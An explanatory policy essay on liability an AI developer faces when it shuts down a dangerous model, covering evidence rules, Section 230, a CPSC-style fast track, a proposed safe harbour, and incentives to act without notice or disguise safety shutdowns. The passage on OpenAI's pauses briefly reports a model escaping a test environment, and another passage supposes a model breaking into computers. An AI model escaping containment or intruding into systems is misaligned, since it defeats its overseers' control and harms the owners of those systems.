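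If a model helped someone commit a crime and the developer then shut it down, the rule should prevent the victim from treating the shutdown as an admission of fault. It would not help the developer against a customer who sued over the shutdown itself. It also might not cover earlier internal messages in which employees discussed whether to stop the model, and those might be the most damaging evidence.

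California's version is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a driver blamed a crash on a gearbox, which the manufacturer later began making from a stronger metal. The state's supreme court let the jury hear about the change because the driver's claim did not depend on proving negligence. It doubted that a mass producer would leave a product unsafe, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence. A large AI developer has a similar incentive to stop a dangerous model, although the court relied on logic rather than data about how manufacturers behave.

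Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act is closer to what a developer would need. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that the online service Prodigy was legally responsible for its users' posts, partly because it removed some offensive ones. The ruling gave online services a reason not to remove anything. Congress passed Section 230(c)(2) the following year to protect them from liability when they restrict access in good faith to material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

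A developer could argue that this law protects it when it cuts off a model that gives people dangerous instructions. A customer would answer that the law covers particular material, not a whole product whose output is mostly useful. The developer's argument would be even weaker if the danger came from the model's actions, such as breaking into computers.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission has a Fast Track program for companies that report a possible defect and are ready to start a recall within 20 working days. If a company qualifies, the commission's staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. A plaintiff might use such a finding in court. A similar program for AI could let a developer report a precautionary shutdown without having to argue with the government over whether the model was dangerous.

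The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited regulation, has asked the antitrust agencies for safe harbours that would shield companies from liability when they work together on AI safety and cybersecurity. A developer that stops its own model needs protection from its customers' legal claims instead, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not provide.

Congress could write a safe harbour for a developer that reasonably believes a model poses a serious danger and shuts it down in good faith. To qualify, the developer should have to keep the weights and logs, tell a regulator why it acted and review the decision within a few days. The protection should not cover shutting down a model because it is unprofitable or to damage a competitor that depends on it. Injured patients and others who never agreed to the developer's terms would need separate treatment, perhaps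 through insurance or a compensation fund.

Such a law would need to last long enough for developers to rely on it, because a developer who must decide quickly whether to stop a model cannot wait to see whether Congress will renew the law. Faegre Drinker warned in September that legal protections for companies sharing cybersecurity information would expire at the end of that month unless Congress acted.

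### Acting sooner and saying less

OpenAI has stopped some of its work early despite the legal risks. It paused training of its most advanced models in August 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and again in September after another escape from a test environment. Later that month it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

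None of these decisions took a model away from its customers. When OpenAI announced the September pause, ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers kept running normally. A delayed release can cost a lot of revenue but usually breaks no contract. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will slow down when few people can sue, but weaker evidence that it would switch off a popular product on the same suspicion.

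Stopping early may even help a developer in court. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida sought a temporary injunction on September 28 to prevent OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it had already paused training its most capable models the week before.

Fear of a lawsuit could also make a developer act sooner. Warning customers gives them time to ask a court for a temporary order blocking the shutdown, so a cautious lawyer might advise switching the model off without notice and explaining afterward. That is good for safety if the danger is real and the shutdown is brief. But it could leave a hospital without a tool it needed that night, when a few hours' notice would have let staff prepare. The developer could reduce this harm by arranging backup models with its most important customers before any emergency.

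A developer might also act quickly but hide its reasons. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Florida's request used OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence. The nonprofits quoted the companies' warnings too. Executives who see this may prefer to call a safety shutdown "maintenance". Customers would then be less likely to learn that the model had damaged their systems, and competitors might keep running models with the same flaw.

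A false explanation for the shutdown would be legally risky as well as harmful, since California's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. A developer does not have to publish everything at once, but it should record its real reasons before the shutdown and give them to a regulator soon afterwards. That record will probably be its best defence if someone later sues over the decision.
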